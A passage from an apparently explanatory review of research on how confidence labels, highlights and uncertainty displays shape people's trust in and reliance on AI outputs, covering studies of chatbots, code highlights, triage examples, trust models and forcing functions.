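| Graphic | None | Red bar | Linked diagram | Red shading |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
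| Right answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Only the word-level display significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the extra right answers and the extra mistakes cancelled out. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten and people had reacted the same way, the display would have raised accuracy by almost five points without making anyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

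People who saw the step-level diagram agreed with the AI about as often as people with no display, but they checked its answers less. They clicked a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because the paper's table gives different percentages from its text, including one with a confidence interval that extends above 100%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of outside checks. This is risky because the same model produced the answer, the arguments and the percentages, so a mistake in one could easily appear in the others.

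The remaining checks did go more often to wrong answers. People who saw the diagram searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. Among people with no display, the two rates did not differ significantly.

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. The researchers left others to test how accurate each estimate was, and noted that such estimates are often overconfident. The answers were also hard to check. One participant who described verifying them carefully got only half right.

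The experiment cannot show the effect of detail alone, because each level of detail also had its own estimator and graphic. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that different levels require different methods in practice, and that a uniform design would have handicapped some of them. Their design is a reasonable way to compare three products that a company might build, but the rise in agreement with word-level marks could have come from the token probabilities, the red shading or the control that let people hide it. To test detail alone, researchers could calculate one score for each claim, then show one group the average for the whole answer and another group the same scores as shading on each claim.

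### Marking what the user will need to change

Some participants used the word-level marks to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise". The marks came from token probabilities, which had proved a poor basis for highlights in an earlier study of programmers. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 employees of a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution written by OpenAI's 2022 Codex model. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens and one with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit.

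In code, as in ordinary text, a token can have a low probability just because other choices would work equally well, such as another name for a new variable. In one task, the low-probability highlights marked the correct keyword "def" but missed "end", which is not a Python keyword.

To find the likely edits, the researchers had earlier asked nine other programmers to correct the same solutions, with six working on each task. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They set the threshold for the other method so that both highlighted about 200 characters in total.

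| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (out of 7) | Not rated | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted, but there was only weak evidence that they were faster than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, since 44% of programmers ran out of time with likely edits highlighted, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions (no highlights and low-probability tokens highlighted).

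Highlights affected programmers' edits only when the marked code looked questionable. Programmers changed or removed 47% of the tokens that the researchers had identified as likely edits when working without highlights, and 65% with them. For low-probability tokens, the share rose only from 23% to 26%.

This study gives little support to the worry that highlights will make people stop checking everything else. With likely edits highlighted, programmers kept 87% of the unmarked tokens, and a rough calculation from the study's averages suggests they kept about the same share when nothing was highlighted. One task gives some cause for concern. Its only highlight was on a "0" that should not have been there, and deleting it made the code pass all the tests but left an error that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw this highlight submitted code with that error, a similar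 share to the other groups, but they did so in 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights and 9.1 with low-probability ones.

The likely-edit highlights were close to an answer key because people had already corrected the same code. The results therefore suggest how useful highlights could be if a system predicted edits very well. A real product would have to predict edits to new code, perhaps from records of how programmers had changed earlier suggestions. Because programmers also edit code for style, some recorded edits would not indicate errors.

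The programmers disliked a mock-up that showed one score for the whole solution, because they would still have to find the bug themselves. They preferred shading to exact probabilities on each token. But some were unsure what to do even when the highlights were good. One said he couldn't tell whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reviews two later experiments on highlighted chatbot text, which also had mixed results. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) found that highlighting text according to its estimated factuality made answers easier to check and increased trust. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) found that highlighting the uncertain parts reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

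### What people think "confidence" means

A label such as "85% confident" also depends on what the reader takes "confident" to mean. Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, interviewed eight US chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for confidence labels on an answer about a drug's side effects. The interviewees gave the word several meanings:

- the probability that the answer is right;
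- the share of the answer that is accurate;
- the share of the answer that comes from the source it cites;
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer.

Several people switched between meanings during the same interview. Each meaning suggests a different response. Someone who thinks that 15% of the answer is false may look for the false part. If they think instead that 85% of it matches a source, they still don't know whether the source is right. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". The label was meant to prompt checks where they are needed, but it could lead her to skip them.

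Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained what they measured. Designers can reduce this ambiguity by describing the evidence behind the number. For example, the "times out of ten" wording that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used is hard to mistake for a share of the answer.

A group of eight young people is too small to show how common each meaning is. The researchers' survey of 1,000 US chatbot users did not ask about meanings. For health advice, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

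### How far a label changes people's opinions

Warren and colleagues then tested labels on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was correct in some screenshots and wrong in others.

The screenshot came in six versions. One had no indicator, and three showed the system's confidence as a small label ("high" or "low"), a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). The fifth showed icons for sources, and the sixth combined these icons with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful.

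People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it at 3.62, a small effect of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Whether the answer was right had about the same effect. People rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, even though one of the wrong answers recommended starting a drug at five times the correct dose.

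The indicator's format had little effect on trust. Trust was highest with the "high" or "low" label, followed by the source icons, and was significantly higher with either of these than with percentages, which most interviewees had preferred. No other differences between the six versions were significant, so no indicator clearly raised or lowered trust compared with showing nothing.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. Trust no longer differed significantly between indicators, and correctness had a very large effect. This is unsurprising, since people who know an answer is wrong don't need a label. We can learn little from this result about everyday use, because people often act on an answer before they find out whether it was right, and they may never find out.

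Average trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that mistakes damage trust more when they are marked as high-confidence, and that cautious indicators may be safer. However, people who saw the high-confidence indicator may have started with more trust to lose. Cautious indicators would also lead people to doubt right answers.

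The experiment measured how much indicators influence people, but it could not measure whether they improve trust calibration. The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of correctness, so following the indicator would not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. With only one conversation, people also could not learn whether the indicator was reliable. They looked at a static image and had no decision to make, so the effect could be larger or smaller for people who have to act on an answer.

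People rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on other topics, whichever indicator they saw. The researchers say confidence indicators seemed to work less well on medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in how high and low confidence affected perceived accuracy.

### Eight ways to mark doubtful text

The appearance of a mark can also suggest what it means. In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration* (Visible Language, 2025), Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues looked for ways to mark doubtful passages in summaries written by language models. The US Department of Defense funded the work, which was for intelligence analysts who have to read large amounts of text. The designers produced about 150 designs and narrowed them to eight with help from language analysts, computer scientists and psychologists.

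Their four criteria were that a mark should show at a glance how serious the doubt is, make sense when the reader thinks about it, leave the text readable, and be easy to build with ordinary web technology. The table gives their assessment of the eight designs on the first and third criteria, along with the idea each mark suggests.

| Mark | What it suggests | Clear at a glance? | Readable when doubt is serious? |
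|---|---|---|---|
| Strikethrough | The passage is a mistake | Yes | Only when the user points at it |
| Transparency | The passage is fading away | Yes | Partly |
| Television static | Something is interfering with a signal | Yes | Only when the user points at it |
| Background fill | Doubt is a quantity, like liquid in a glass | Yes | Partly |
| Background pattern | No obvious meaning | No | Partly |
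| Blurred text | Certain passages are in focus | Yes | Only when the user points at it |
| Zig-zag underline | The passage is unfinished | No | Yes |
| Heavier type | The passage stands out | Possibly too subtle | Yes |

The two marks that leave every word readable are among the least clear at a glance. Three of the five that are clear at a glance hide the most doubtful text, which is what an analyst most needs to read. Strikethrough also implies that a passage should be rejected, so a claim with a 70% chance of being right would look like an error. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that transparency and blur encourage a healthier view of certainty as a matter of degree.

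These are designers' judgements, supported by interviews, surveys and informal tests. The team did not run a controlled comparison of the eight marks, so this work does not show whether a zig-zag underline leads to better decisions than a blur. The team published code for all eight so that others could test them.

A mark could also show what kind of doubt applies, which might help the programmer who did not know what to do with a highlight. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish five kinds of uncertainty in a summary:

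- **Meaning:** the model may have misread a technical term or a piece of jargon.
- **Reference:** it may have connected a word such as "they" or "there" to the wrong thing.
- **Conjecture:** it may have filled a gap with an assumption.
- **Credibility:** it may have taken a joke or a lie seriously.
- **Evidence:** it may have made a claim that nothing in the sources supports.

The categories apply to claims in the summary, not to gaps in the source. If five minutes of a recording are inaudible and the summary includes this fact, the summary is accurate even if no one knows what was said.

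If the physician's summary had a "reference" mark on "no family history of breast cancer", she would know to reread the note and check whose family it describes. With an "evidence" mark, she would know to check whether any note mentions family history at all. To produce such marks, a system would have to recognise why a claim is doubtful, not just that it is. Armstrong and colleagues developed the categories in discussions with experts, describe them as provisional and leave testing them to later studies.

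## How users form trust in a system

Two people can react differently to the same confidence label because they already have different opinions of the system. Suppose an emergency department's triage tool marks a patient "can wait, 95% confident". The nurse's response depends on that label, but also on what her colleagues say about the tool, how it performed last week and how ill the patient looks. Several models describe how such information shapes people's trust and how that trust affects their actions.

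### What trust is based on

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, described how one person comes to trust another at work, and much of the psychology of trust in AI builds on their model. One input is the person's propensity to trust, meaning her general willingness to trust others. The rest are her perceptions of three qualities in the other party:

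- **Ability** is skill in a particular area, so someone may trust a colleague's analysis but not let him call an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is a wish to do her good, apart from any profit motive.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that she finds acceptable.

The output is a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party. She compares this trust, *T*, with the risk she perceives in the situation for reasons unrelated to that party, *R*, and takes the risk if

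$$T > R.$$

A nurse could therefore trust the triage tool equally for two patients, yet follow its "can wait" advice for a sprained wrist and ignore it for chest pain. The outcome then changes her view of the tool's qualities, and that affects her next decision. The inequality only illustrates the decision, because the model has no common scale for trust and risk.

The three qualities can vary separately, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who is able and honest but has no attachment to a particular employee. The employee may hesitate to admit a mistake to him because he might use the information to benefit the company at her expense. They also treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking a risk. By that standard, a nurse who re-examines every patient after reading the tool's recommendation takes little risk by using the tool, even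 if she always agrees with it.

Lee and See use three corresponding kinds of information for machines: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The triage badge is about performance, an explanation that the tool weighs pulse, age and symptoms is about process, and a notice that it was designed for adults is about purpose.

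People also use one kind of information to infer another. A nurse who sees the tool handle difficult cases well may conclude that its method is sound. Trust falls when these kinds of information conflict, for example when the hospital says the tool is for spotting emergencies but it keeps missing them. Trust tends to be sturdier when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one.

People can acquire this information in different orders. In romantic relationships, trust often starts with predictable behaviour and ends with faith in the other person's motives. But Muir and Moray found that operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose began with faith in it and judged its predictability later. Hospital staff are likely to approach a triage tool as those operators did, since they will probably hear what it is for before they see it work.

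Lee and See argue that people absorb this information by calculation, by analogy and by feeling, and that feeling has the strongest influence. Someone who calculates might count how often the badge was right. Someone who reasons by analogy might put the tool in a familiar category, such as "approved medical equipment", and trust it accordingly. Gossip can also affect trust. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in one experiment a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

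Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, analysed 127 experiments from 101 papers published between 2002 and 2013. They grouped the influences on trust differently, into three layers. Dispositional trust comes from a person's lasting tendencies, situational trust from circumstances such as time pressure and risk, and learned trust from experience with the system. These layers help explain why the same badge can have different effects on a cautious nurse, a hurried nurse and a nurse who saw the tool fail yesterday.

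However, these layers don't predict errors in a simple way. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people with a high tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for people with a low tendency, even though more trusting people might be expected to miss more. Circumstances can also change what people learn from a mistake. When a car navigation aid made errors, trust and reliance fell further among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident they could find their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

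### From actual to perceived trustworthiness

Trust models written for AI deal more directly with whether the user's impression of the system is accurate. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) stresses that engineers can build a reliable system but cannot program people to trust it, because trust depends on what people infer about the system. People can misjudge a system's trustworthiness in either direction.

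*How Do We Assess the Trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes how users rely on cues to judge a system's actual trustworthiness. How accurately they judge it depends on whether the cues are relevant (actually related to trustworthiness) and available, and on whether users detect them and use them properly.

The badge can fail at any of these points. Its percentages may have little to do with whether recommendations are right, or the software may hide them in a menu. The nurse may not notice the badge, or she may take 95% to mean that the tool has already checked its answer. These failures can compound. Suppose the badge's percentages correlate at 0.6 with whether recommendations are right, the nurse's judgement correlates at 0.5 with the badge, and she has no other information about whether they are right. Her judgement then correlates at only 0.6 × 0.5 =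 0.3 with whether the recommendations are right. Redesigning the badge so that she follows it perfectly could raise this to 0.6 at most.

One person's judgement can also become a cue for someone else. If a respected consultant trusts the tool because of its attractive screen, and ten nurses trust it because he does, their agreement adds no evidence that it works.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that a user trusts an AI system to keep to a particular contract, explicit or assumed. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep to it, and the user's trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes the trust. Researchers could test this by making the system worse without changing its appearance. If people's trust stays the same, something other than the system's trustworthiness must be causing it.

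The contract matters because one badge can suggest several contracts. "95% confident" could mean that 95% of such recommendations are right, but a nurse might take it to mean that the tool will not send a heart attack patient to the waiting room. If most of the tool's few mistakes involved heart attacks, it could meet the first contract but not the second. Trust can therefore be warranted for one contract and unwarranted for another, and a questionnaire with only the question "Do you trust the tool?" would not distinguish them.

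In the MATCH model, from *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022), users may examine a cue carefully if they have the time, ability and motivation. Otherwise they use shortcuts, such as "precise numbers are scientific" or "a well-known company makes good products". Shortcuts are often useful, but a company can exploit them by adding cues that are easy to produce but don't indicate quality. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend cues that are hard to fake. In a hospital, these might be the results of an independent trial.

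### One badge, several impressions

In these models, an uncertainty display is one cue among many, and users can interpret it in different ways. A badge of 95% may suggest that the tool is competent, while a badge of 55% could suggest either that it is weak or that it is honest about its limits. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which is about whether a system works, from moral trust, which is about whether it seems ethical and sincere. A low percentage could reduce a nurse's performance trust while raising her moral trust, and an average of the two might not change.

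Earlier experiments offer some evidence for both readings. In the study of breast cancer care, showing a low confidence score produced less trust than showing no score, which fits the reading of uncertainty as weakness. Xu, Song and Lee found that a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust, which fits the reading of uncertainty as honesty better. Neither result proves that participants drew these inferences, since people may also have less trust in an uncertain answer just because it is less likely to be right. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants separately about the system's competence and its sincerity.

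The models also make different predictions about what happens when the nurse's circumstances change. Suppose a hospital compares two badges that look identical, one showing a percentage that varies with the tool's accuracy and the other always showing 95%. The table shows what two of the models imply about a "can wait" recommendation.

| Change | Mayer and colleagues | MATCH |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake would be more serious | The nurse follows the advice less often, with either badge | She examines the badge more closely, so its quality matters more |
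| The department gets busier | No change, unless her trust or the perceived risk changes | She relies on shortcuts, so both badges affect her in much the same way |

The model by Mayer and colleagues and MATCH differ most clearly when a patient has chest pain and the badge is informative. In the Mayer model, the higher risk makes the nurse less likely to follow "can wait" at any given level of trust. MATCH implies that she will study the badge more carefully. If she has learned that a displayed 99% is almost always right, the closer look could make her more willing to follow the badge than a quick glance would.

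A real nurse might do both, because MATCH describes how she arrives at her level of trust, and Mayer and colleagues describe what she does with it. An experiment that varied the stakes, the time pressure and the quality of the badge could show which step matters more. For example, if busy nurses responded equally to both badges, improving the tool's confidence scores would help them little until they had time to use the scores.

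### Trusting an unfamiliar system quickly

Some users don't have time to learn from experience how much to trust a system. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) consider military coalitions, where an analyst may have to use another country's software for the first time during an operation. The situation may also differ from those in the system's training data. They propose that such a system explain its outputs and show its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what it has learned.

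In one example, an image classifier identifies enemy vehicles, and an explanation shows that it classified one vehicle by its camouflage pattern. The analyst suspects a mistake because she knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different kinds of vehicle. A measure of epistemic uncertainty would not have warned her, because this vehicle resembles those in the training data.

Another vehicle has a camouflage pattern that was not in the training data. The classifier reports high epistemic uncertainty, so the analyst knows not to rely on its answer. An explanation alone might have misled her, because the network's internal features mean little for an image so unlike its training images. Explanations and uncertainty estimates thus each reveal an error that the other would not.

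Tomsett and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and they did not test it on users. It assumes that the analyst knows about camouflage and that the explanation is faithful to what the network did, although they note that some popular explanation methods fail basic checks of this. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with reviews and law questions, adding explanations to a confidence score brought no significant improvement. This doesn't refute the proposal, because the participants had no special knowledge and the system did not display epistemic uncertainty, but the benefit of combining explanations with epistemic uncertainty still needs to be shown.

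### How trust changes after errors

Older experiments on industrial control systems followed trust over time. Lee and See report that trust falls and then recovers after a temporary fault. After a permanent fault, it goes on falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. Neither change happens at once. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau},$$

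where *T* is the user's trust, *C* is the system's current capability on the same scale, and the time constant τ measures how slowly trust adjusts. Suppose the nurse correctly believes that the triage tool is right 90% of the time, a software update lowers its accuracy to 60%, and τ is two weeks. Her estimate will be about 71% after two weeks and 64% after four. Until it catches up, she will trust the tool too much. In Lee and Moray's experiments, a time-series model of this general kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance.

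The equation treats rises and falls alike, but people do not. Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, summarise three patterns from more recent work:

- Trust at one moment strongly predicts trust at the next.
- Failures change trust more than successes do.
- With a system of constant reliability, adjustments become smaller as people gain experience.

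The third pattern is sensible when a system never changes, since an experienced user learns little from one more error. But software changes, and a nurse who has used the tool for two years may be slower to notice a bad update than one who started last week. Marusich and colleagues point out that most of these studies used systems with constant reliability, so there is less evidence about how trust responds when reliability changes.

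The predictability of an error can matter more than its size. In the control-system experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to compensate for the constant one. People also rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. If the triage tool always underestimates how ill elderly patients are, a nurse who knows this can correct for it. Errors on tasks that people consider easy are especially damaging, according to Everett and colleagues, perhaps because people conclude that they cannot rely on the system for anything harder.

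When a system started out unreliable, trust and reliance stayed lower even after it improved. Some experiments found that trust dropped sharply once reliability fell below a certain level, but their estimates of that level varied (90%, 70% and 60%). Lee and See conclude that no single figure applies to every system.

A failure in one part of a system need not lower people's trust in the rest. When one automatic controller in a simulated plant failed, operators' trust in similar but independent controllers did not decline. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and it depends on people being able to tell the functions apart. A triage tool may use separate models for children and adults, but if advice from both appears on the same screen with the same badge, an error with a child could lower the nurse's trust in the advice about adults.

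Whether trust recovers depends partly on whether users can see the system improve. Operators who switch an automatic pump to manual control can't see how well the automation would have done, which may be why their trust doesn't fully recover when it becomes reliable again. Small initial differences in trust can grow for the same reason. An operator who starts with slightly more trust may use the system, see it work and trust it more, while a colleague who starts with slightly less may never use it enough to see that it works.

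When a triage tool displays its advice, a nurse can see the recommendations even if she ignores them, so Lee and See give reason to expect some recovery in her trust. But in the model by Mayer and colleagues, people change their perceptions based on the outcomes of risks they have taken, so a nurse who has stopped following the tool would have little to learn from. A hospital could test these predictions by continuing to show the advice to some nurses who had stopped following it and hiding it from others.

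Stated trust and reliance may also respond differently to errors. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), that introduced AI errors under controlled conditions. After the errors, participants' reliance fell less than their trust ratings, and they continued to rely on the system too much. If this is common, a hospital that surveyed its nurses' trust after an AI failure could wrongly conclude that they had become careful. But this is only one experiment, and changes in trust ratings are hard to compare with changes in how often people follow advice.

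### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust software. Baltes and colleagues describe three requirements for trust that recur in the philosophical debate: the trusting person must be vulnerable to betrayal, and must be able to rely on the other party to be both competent and willing to do what she trusts it to do. A triage tool can be competent, but on this view it has no will and cannot betray anyone. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and accused companies of using the term for ethics washing. If he is right, a nurse who uses the tool relies on it, as she would on a chair, but does not trust it.

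Mayer and colleagues offer some support for this objection by limiting their model to parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own. They argue that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) similarly finds that ability translates fairly well to software, while benevolence and integrity do not.

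An experiment in a simulated pasteurisation plant suggests that the difference between trusting a machine and trusting a person affects behaviour. Participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person, although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust in the automation was a better predictor of whether participants would hand over control than trust in the supposed person was. With the supposed person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy participants thought they appeared, which did not matter with the machine. Trust fell quickly in both cases when performance declined, so some of what researchers know about trust between people seems to apply to automation too.

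One reply is that software has no intentions but its designers do. Lee and See make this point when they replace benevolence with purpose. When the nurse asks whether the triage tool is "on her side", she can reasonably be asking whether the company designed it to protect patients or to shorten queues. With this reply we can still use the word "trust", but the trust is then partly in the people who designed the tool rather than in the tool itself.

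Everett and colleagues reply on psychological grounds that people apply social rules to AI systems and judge their intentions, whatever those systems are. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This gives researchers a reason to measure perceived honesty and good will. It doesn't answer the philosophers, because people can be mistaken about what deserves trust, as some of the philosophers fear they are with AI.

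Other philosophers defend trust in AI by adapting existing theories or by treating it as different from trust between people. The dispute matters in practice because some accounts hold that trust excludes monitoring. On these accounts, someone who watches another party closely can be disappointed but not betrayed. Ferrario and Loi argue on this basis that explanations cannot directly add to trust in AI, since reading them is a form of monitoring. The same argument would apply to a confidence badge that prompts the nurse to examine patients herself whenever the tool is unsure. The badge could make her decisions safer while reducing how much she relies on trust.

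## Getting users to act on uncertainty

A confidence badge on a triage tool makes patients safer only if the nurse does something useful when the badge shows low confidence. She may see a low percentage and follow the advice anyway because she doesn't know what to look for, has no time to look, or has little to lose if the advice is wrong.

People who suspect an error often accept it anyway. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with a chatbot answer. Two of the three answers broke a stated requirement. The researchers later pointed out each error and asked whether participants had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed the specific problem had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who said they had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who had noticed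 nothing. Some of these suspicions may be hindsight, since people reported them after hearing about the errors. Still, the result matters for uncertainty displays because a low confidence score gives users little more than this kind of suspicion.

### When a check is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses an idea from behavioural economics to explain why people skip checks. People weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort it takes. If an AI's explanation doesn't reduce that effort, it shouldn't reduce over-reliance either.

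We can write the choice as an inequality. Let *e* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check would catch, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of the check. A check is worth making if

$$e \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a short function. If she misses an error, she will lose 60 minutes later. Reading the function carefully takes 5 minutes and would catch 80% of errors.

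| Situation | Chance of error | Errors caught | Her loss | Expected saving | Cost of check | Worth it for her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 90% | 10% | 80% | 60 min | 4.8 min | 5 min | No |
| Score of 70% | 30% | 80% | 60 min | 14.4 min | 5 min | Yes |
| 70%, in a language she barely knows | 30% | 10% | 60 min | 1.8 min | 5 min | No |
| 70%, but the code is long | 30% | 80% | 60 min | 14.4 min | 20 min | No |
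| 70%, but a colleague does most of the repair | 30% | 80% | 10 min | 2.4 min | 5 min | No |

A calibrated score gives her only the chance of error. In the last three rows the warning is correct, but she still has no good reason to check. To change her decision, someone would have to show her what to look for, make the check quicker, or make her bear more of the loss. In the last row, her employer would want her to check, because somebody still has to spend an hour on the repair.

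The inequality assumes that checking never makes her replace right code with wrong code. Few people do this arithmetic explicitly, but they seem to respond to the stakes. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile.

### Quick checks on visible errors

An uncertainty display should help most when users can check an output in seconds and recognise an error by looking. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a display on such a task. Its 120 participants produced training data for self-driving cars by correcting boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. One group saw the edges of each box coloured on a scale from blue (the model was certain of the edge's position) to red (it was uncertain).

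Quality was measured as the area that a box shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered. The model's boxes averaged 86.9%. Participants raised this to 88.3% without the colours and 89.0% with them, and the colours also cut the average time per image from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds. Participants tended to adjust the uncertain boxes and leave well-placed ones alone when they had the colours, and to do the opposite when they didn't.

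These gains are small and somewhat fragile. The gain in quality was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the model's boxes, although it remained significant on the harder images. The time saving across all images was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction.

### Guidance on what people and the AI do well

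A physician can't judge a diagnosis as easily as these participants could judge a box, so learning that the software is unsure may leave her unsure too. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) address this problem in *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'* In a preregistered experiment, with plans recorded before data collection, they compared AI recommendations alone, recommendations with an uncertainty display, and recommendations with both the display and guidance on what humans and the AI can each do.

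Uncertainty displays alone improved neither the joint performance of people and AI nor people's understanding of the AI. Adding the guidance significantly increased correct self-reliance (keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong). Overall performance improved only "to some extent", possibly because such cases are rare, as they were among the physician's 100 scans.

From this kind of guidance, the physician could learn that the software is good at finding faint patterns but confuses old scars with tumours. She would then interpret a score of 60% differently for a scarred breast than for an unscarred one. Schäfer and colleagues also found signs that the difficulty and type of case affected performance, while numeracy and familiarity with the display did not. If so, teaching users to read probabilities would help less than telling them where the AI tends to fail.

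Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, found more encouraging results for uncertainty information without such guidance. They gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high uncertainty information. Both moderate and high levels improved participants' understanding of the AI and reduced their mental load, and these two changes statistically accounted for more appropriate reliance. But participants' understanding wasn't randomly assigned, so those who understood the AI better may have relied on it more appropriately for other reasons, such as greater medical skill.

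Jaki and colleagues recommend a moderate amount of information, partly because a high amount did not make the system seem more transparent. This is a weak reason, because perceived transparency was the only factor they studied that did not help explain appropriate reliance.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make users reflect rather than let them skip the effort. A common one makes users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that this reduces over-reliance and can improve joint performance.

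Users don't like forced reflection. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that they rate it as less useful than interfaces that let them act quickly, so a company that chose features by user ratings would probably drop it. The paper also reports a test of an AI tool for literature reviews, in which 22 of 63 participants said after a short session that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks.

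*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support in a study of 108 people, 18 for each kind. Participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with the suggestion and one kind of support.

Results from the second step show that committing to an answer first is a limited safeguard. When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42%). They switched about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, and their accuracy rose only from about 65% alone to about 68%, well below the AI's accuracy of about 78%.

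In the third step, showing the AI's confidence beside the user's own significantly improved accuracy. Asking users to enter their own confidence increased their engagement, as the researchers measured it, but neither this nor having the AI ask questions that prompted reflection significantly improved accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about the other three supports. The abstract reports that text explanations and a chart of past performance improved accuracy, but the results section describes the chart's effect as borderline and gives conflicting figures for visual explanations.

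With 18 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit from reflection. Chen and colleagues also tested each group's improvement separately, and a significant gain in one group but not in another doesn't show that the first group's support works better. Every participant had already answered alone, so the study can't show what forced reflection adds for people who would otherwise see the AI's answer immediately.

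### Warning users about a system's limitations

A hospital could also tell users about a system's weaknesses before they start using it. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 UK adults who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

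Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident examples, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the AI's prediction a lot. The researchers then compared each person's trust ratings and accuracy estimates with how well the AI had performed on the cases that person saw.

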